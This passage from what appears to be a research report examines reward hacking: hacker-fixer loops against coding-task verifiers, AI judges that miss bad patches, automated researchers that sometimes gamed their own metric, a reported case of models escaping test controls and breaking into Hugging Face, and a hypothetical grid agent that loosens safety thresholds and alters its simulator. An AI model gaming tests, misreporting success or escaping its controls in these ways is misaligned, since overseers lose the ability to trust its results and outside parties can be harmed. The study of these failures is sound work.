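In one Terminal Bench task, for example, the agent had to repair a function in Astropy, a library for astronomers. Even with a separate verifier, the agent could submit altered tests along with its repair, so the fixer accepted only the repaired file and added its own tests. The hacker then disabled the comparison function those tests used. The fixer wrote a replacement, the hacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests. In further attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped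 tests or quit early. After the fixer dealt with these, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts, even with the source code.

Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance. On the Astropy task, the single repair left the comparison function exposed, and Opus 5 beat it all three times. Across all the tasks, Opus 5 with the source code succeeded 83% of the time against single repairs that had passed the same checks on honest work, and 63% of the time against the loop's repairs. In their text, Zeng and colleagues report a smaller gap because they quote 72.5% for single repairs, but those repairs skipped the checks and accepted only 83% of honest work.

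Three checks account for the better record on honest work. An AI reviewer looks for patches that change what the task requires, the verifier has to accept every known honest solution, and a new solver attempts the task. Without all three, the share of honest work accepted fell from 91% to 71%. On one task, the patched verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one, because the patch had left out a file that no earlier solution had needed.

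### Patches that only look right

Both loops test a patch by running it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, evaluated an AI judge that reads the patch instead. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, wrote wrong fixes that passed the hidden tests, then wrote new tests to catch those fixes.

Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed the correct fix. Some of the faults were mundane, such as importing a function from the wrong place. In a run that didn't filter out faulty tests, the AI judge rated seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was.

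Eight tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and a newer model would probably write better tests. Rajan's later system keeps a test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data used to train an open coding model. But each test has to catch only one known wrong fix, so others may still pass.

The number of loopholes Rajan found also depended on the attacker. Sonnet 4 could pass 22% of 49 tasks with a wrong fix, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could pass 58%. Both had seen part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 could pass 32%. Human repairs also left loopholes. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that OpenAI had recommended and then disowned. Sonnet 5.5 still hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new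 version, in at most two attempts each.

### Training on a patched verifier

None of these experiments trains the attacker against the patched verifier, although that would be the hardest test of premise 5. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work. The nearest example is SocioHack, where the trained model kept finding loopholes, but the patches were hasty.

Evidence on whether better tests improve training is limited and mixed. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three collections of coding tasks and reported gains from training on them. Rajan also cites a preregistered comparison on short programming problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. Neither result shows whether an optimizer would eventually get past the stronger tests.

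### Automated researchers

A designer can also leave the metric alone and train the model to behave better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- giving in to jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safety training) and to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads)
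- power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking.

For each failure, five agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about half an hour on one graphics chip. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

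The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If any benchmark failed to improve, the mean was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting just one. When Chen and colleagues optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

With several benchmarks, the best methods improved all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. The side effects are less certain because Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

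Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the one with the highest score, which is probably partly due to luck. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one, according to the same summary. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

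These agents are optimizers too, and they sometimes gamed their own metric. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

Another trial tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. But the two models are close in ability, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit that produced the scores.

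The study provides little evidence about failures that nobody has named, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues chose each unseen benchmark to test the same underlying failure in a new setting. Success on an unseen deception benchmark, for example, shows that a remedy works on new examples of that kind of deception, but gives no evidence about failures outside the ten. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*; the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

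The hacker-fixer loop has an advantage here because the hacker's goal is to pass by any means other than doing the task. The loop can therefore find loopholes that nobody has listed, if something in it can tell a hack from honest work. For the automated researchers, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier AI systems to predict the failures of the next. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark, although someone would still have to notice the first examples.

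## What extra capability does not give the designer

Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument was that better tools don't help the designer because the optimizer improves too. To defend it, we need to find a disadvantage for the designer that remains however good both sides become. The strongest candidate is that it is hard to say what counts as a hack, a difficulty that limits even the hacker-fixer loop.

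### Deciding what counts as a loophole

A compiler can catch memory errors because the rule against them is the same for every program. But whether a high score comes from a loophole depends on what the designer wanted, which she may not have written down or even decided.

Better tools help if the designer knows what she wants but can't see what happened. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was holding the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In another case, an image program had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. It hid each photograph's details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, then used the pattern to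 rebuild the photograph. A good AI assistant might find such a pattern, and the designer would recognise the trick as soon as she heard about it.

No assistant can look up a decision the designer hasn't made. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic and scored them on public health and the economy. Larger models tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They counted this as a failure because their true reward included the political cost of restricting people before there were clear signs of illness. Many health officials would call it good policy. An assistant could predict the consequences of restricting early or waiting, but the designer would still have to decide which she prefers.

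When a designer has settled intentions but hasn't written them down, extra capability helps both the designer and the optimizer. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) was early to point out that a more capable AI predicts human intentions more accurately but also pursues a badly specified goal more effectively.

Another argument for premise 5 is that feedback from the metric is easier to get than information about what the designer wants. The metric scores every attempt, so the optimizer can collect as much feedback as its computing power allows. Information about the designer's intention comes from people, who are slow. A model that judges the optimizer's work can invent any number of new test cases, but it can't label the difficult ones unless somebody tells it what the designer wants. Training the judge and the optimizer against each other, so that both improve, doesn't fix this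 shortage of labels.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 100,000 attempts and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about eight working years. If an AI judge settled the clear cases and referred only 1% to a person, the person's review would take about a month. Optimists reply that a few human answers can cover many cases this way, because language models have already learned a lot about what people mean. How many cases they can cover is an open question, and the time saved is worthless wherever the judge is confident and wrong.

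Scarce information doesn't explain every failure, either. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity tests got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was already obvious to OpenAI that a model shouldn't break into another company to do well in a test, and a language model asked to judge the matter by OpenAI's published rules would almost certainly have got it right. But that knowledge never reached the verifier or the process that rewarded the models. So even if the information problem has no complete solution, developers may still be a long way from the limit it sets. They could prevent many failures just by giving the model a way to report that a task looks impossible, without learning anything new about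 human intentions.

### Recognising 95% of the loopholes

We can add recognition to the earlier model, in which both sides multiply their hours of searching by k. Let q be the recognisable share, the fraction of loopholes that the designer would recognise on seeing them. She closes those when she finds them. The rest stay open however long she searches, so

expected loopholes only the optimizer has ≈ k(AN/M) × [(1 − q) + q × e^(−kD/M)]

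The table uses Anderson's figures for bugs and testing hours. The formula and results are original to this report and only illustrative, since nobody has measured q for a real metric.

| Both sides' hours multiplied by | q = 100% | q = 99% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 37 | 37 | 40 |
| 400 | 7 | 11 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 100 | 500 |

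Recognition hardly matters at first, because the designer hasn't come across most of the loopholes yet, but later it matters more than anything else. With q at 95%, the number falls from about 40 to 27, then climbs because by then she has closed nearly everything she can recognise and the optimizer is still searching. At k = 1,000, about 50 loopholes remain, compared with 0.05 for a designer who recognises them all. To reach 0.05, she would have to recognise 19,999 of every 20,000 loopholes, even with unlimited time to search.

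The formula keeps q fixed, which is probably wrong. An assistant that explains what a trick does would raise q, and a stronger optimizer that finds subtler tricks would lower it. The model in SocioHack flagged only 37% of its own exploits. Once the designer has found nearly everything she can recognise, the optimizer's total shrinks only if the unrecognised share falls faster than k rises. If both sides become ten times as productive, she has to cut that share to less than a tenth of its earlier value.

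The formula also counts every unrecognised loophole as equally bad. Some are hard to recognise because they are close to honest work, and those may do little harm. Others could do a great deal of harm, as when a navigation system gradually changes where its users want to go.

### New abilities

The argument so far has assumed a fixed list of loopholes that both sides search. A more capable optimizer can also exploit loopholes that did not matter when the designer tested the metric.

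In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, a model controlled a car joining a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes, but the metric rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car before it could merge, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed. This raised the score but made the average commute longer, because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

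The smaller models could also have parked the car, but they didn't. Pan and colleagues varied model size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and found abrupt changes of this kind in four of nine settings. A designer who had tested only the smaller models and extended the trend would have had no warning. In another traffic test, the researchers kept the model the same size but let it control acceleration more finely, and its score stayed about level while the true reward fell.

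A patch can also lead a capable optimizer to a worse exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents that earned points for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers patched this, the agents broke the simulator itself. OpenAI also reports that its language models' reward hacks have become more complex as the models have become more capable, though most are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website.

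Extra ability doesn't always go into cheating, though. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, on the Atari game Riverraid, the metric rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible and the true reward was the game score. Larger models mostly flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rose together. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start.)

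The designer partly controls whether new options keep appearing. If she allows only listed actions, a stronger optimizer may find better combinations of them but can't add to the list. Developers usually give stronger agents more tools and longer tasks instead. As long as they do, this problem grows with capability, and earlier tests of the metric become less useful.

### Moving second

The designer usually settles the metric before the optimizer trains on it, so she can test it only on work that already exists. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score goes with real quality early in training, but optimization then pushes the model towards unfamiliar kinds of output, where superficial features dominate the score. A metric that was accurate on everything she tested can therefore be wrong about most of what the trained model produces.

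Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out how much a designer would have to specify in advance. In their model, the designer scores every possible outcome before the agent knows what its environment will allow. The agent then learns exactly which outcomes it can bring about and pursues the highest-scoring one.

In the simplest version, each outcome is either acceptable or not, and only one in L turns out to be attainable. Describing one acceptable outcome is nearly useless, because the agent probably can't reach it. The designer needs something like a contingency plan that covers about L acceptable outcomes. If s is the share of all outcomes that are acceptable, and v is the chance of an acceptable result that she insists on, then

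bits of information needed ≥ L × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

The part in square brackets measures how far her instructions have to shift the odds from s to v. Suppose one outcome in a million is acceptable, one in a billion is attainable, and she would settle for a 50% chance. (These numbers are this reference's own.) The bracketed part is then about 9 bits, so she needs at least 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. That much data would fit on a memory stick, but if she supplied it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, she would have to make at least 9 billion choices, because each would provide at most one bit.

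Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They suppose that specifying a single outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once somebody identifies it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

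The result depends on an assumption that makes the designer's job look much harder than it is. In the basic theorem, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. That argument assumes a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome within it. In practice, keeping the lights on all day is far easier than bringing about one exact record of a day's events. With groups that broad, L could be quite small.

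The designer also doesn't have to make the metric permanent, as Marklund and colleagues point out. She can correct the agent as she watches it work, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Because she can respond, the agent has less of an advantage from acting after she sets the metric. The size of that advantage depends on how much harm the agent can do before she responds. AI monitoring shortens the delay, but a more capable agent does more in the meantime.

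### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A designer who relies on AI judges needs them to be right where the optimizer is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

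More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of it. If the trend continues, AI checkers will share more errors with the models they check as people come to depend on them more.

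A judge that grades against its own answers will pass a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating matters when a weaker model checks a stronger one. Some of the stronger model's correct work fails because the judge's own answer is wrong, and a model whose honest work often fails has more to gain from a hack.

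Using a different or more expensive judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when run at higher effort. Referring only unclear cases to a person would miss these errors, because the decision model was confident about them. The cause could be shared training or conventions that the human raters followed without writing them down. The data don't show which, and the study covered only two decision models.

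None of these studies measured reward hacking, so they are indirect evidence. As models become more alike, they may get better at finding each other's tricks but worse at recognising them as tricks. In that case, a second AI judge adds less protection than a different kind of check, such as a compiler, a proof or a person who knows the subject.

The designer's AI may also have its own metric to exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a method in which one program sets practice tasks for two learners and gets a higher reward the further the first learner outscores the second. The aim is to generate tasks that are difficult but possible. When researchers tried it on a robot-control problem, the program seemed to distinguish between the learners, and it applied stronger forces to the one that was supposed to do badly. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart. Similarly,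 a designer who rewards an AI tester for the number of loopholes it reports could expect many doubtful reports.

### What the designer has on her side

Access to the verifier's source code was the designer's biggest advantage in the hacker-fixer experiments, and that advantage shrinks as agents get better at inferring or extracting what they aren't supposed to see.

The designer can also test the metric before much depends on it. A programmer who wanted an agent to explore the game Pokémon Red rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent left the first room and then stopped in the starting town, where the moving water and flowers kept producing new images. He saw why it was stuck and raised the threshold for what counted as new, which got the agent exploring the rest of the map. Trial runs work very well when the failure is this visible and does no harm. They are less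 informative if the final model is much stronger than the one in the trial, as with the car that stopped merging, or if it can distinguish a trial from real use. AI help makes trials easier to run and review, so the designer can do more of them, but she learns less from each one.

A reset can undo the consequences of any hack, however clever, as long as they stay inside the machine. It would not have undone the break-in at Hugging Face. Resets therefore become less useful as agents gain access to more of the outside world.

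The designer also controls the training, so she can stop it early or keep the model close to its original behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer provides about her preferences, some metric and some limit on optimization let the agent do better than any policy chosen without that information. The theorem needs a mild condition and doesn't identify the limit. She keeps this control however capable the models become, but using it on a stronger model means giving up more of what the model could have done.

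Running the optimizer first is the advantage most likely to grow. A software company can rarely test its defences with its real attackers, but a developer can take the model she is about to train, tell it to cheat, and fix the loopholes it finds. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the model would find a certain hack once in 10,000 ordinary attempts. She would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, but only about 300 if telling the model to cheat made the hack a hundred times as common. This rehearsal improves as the model does, but it can still fail if the model declines to cheat, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in the audit, or if training later produces a model that finds new hacks. She can repeat the rehearsal during training, though she still has to recognise the hacks when they appear.

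### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people who expect designers to keep up rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives two examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the idea to AI-written code. People miss a lot of bugs, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. Mozilla's engineers used AI in much the same way.

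Checking a finished sudoku means checking every rule, whereas someone who tries out a website learns that it works for her but very little about whether it is secure. Firefox worked well for most of its users while it still had hundreds of security bugs.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several gaps between producing an answer and checking one. One is factual, as when picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. Another is computational, as with problems whose solutions are quick to check but apparently slow to find. Most computer scientists believe such problems exist, but nobody has proved it, and whether they do is the question of whether P equals NP. The third is aesthetic. A model can prefer a stronger model's work to its own without being able to match it, but no objective measure can establish whether the preference is right. The designer's advantage is secure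 in tasks like sudoku, but much less so when success is partly a matter of taste.

Checking is also harder against an adversary. To accept one honest answer, the designer only has to be right about that answer, but a verifier used in training has to be right about every answer the optimizer might submit, including those it produces because the verifier is wrong about them. The designer can reject anything borderline and ask for a clearer solution. This works if clear solutions exist, but it also rejects some honest work and doesn't catch flawed work that looks excellent.

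*Variation in Verification* (2025) compared how well models solved problems with how well they judged other models' solutions. Better solvers were better judges overall, but the gain depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability, while on hard problems it barely rose. A problem that was hard for the models of 2025 may be of medium difficulty for their successors, so extra ability can come to help more with checking any given task. If people keep giving AI systems the hardest tasks they can attempt, checking may stay weak on the tasks where it matters most.

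*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a much wider disagreement about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. It tentatively attributes to Paul Christiano the view that they are. If so, delegation is workable almost everywhere, and a designer can have AI systems repair her metrics and then reject the bad repairs herself. Otherwise, more capable assistants give her more repairs that she can't assess. The answer may depend on the kind of check available, since running the tests exposed bad patches that Rajan's AI judge had approved.
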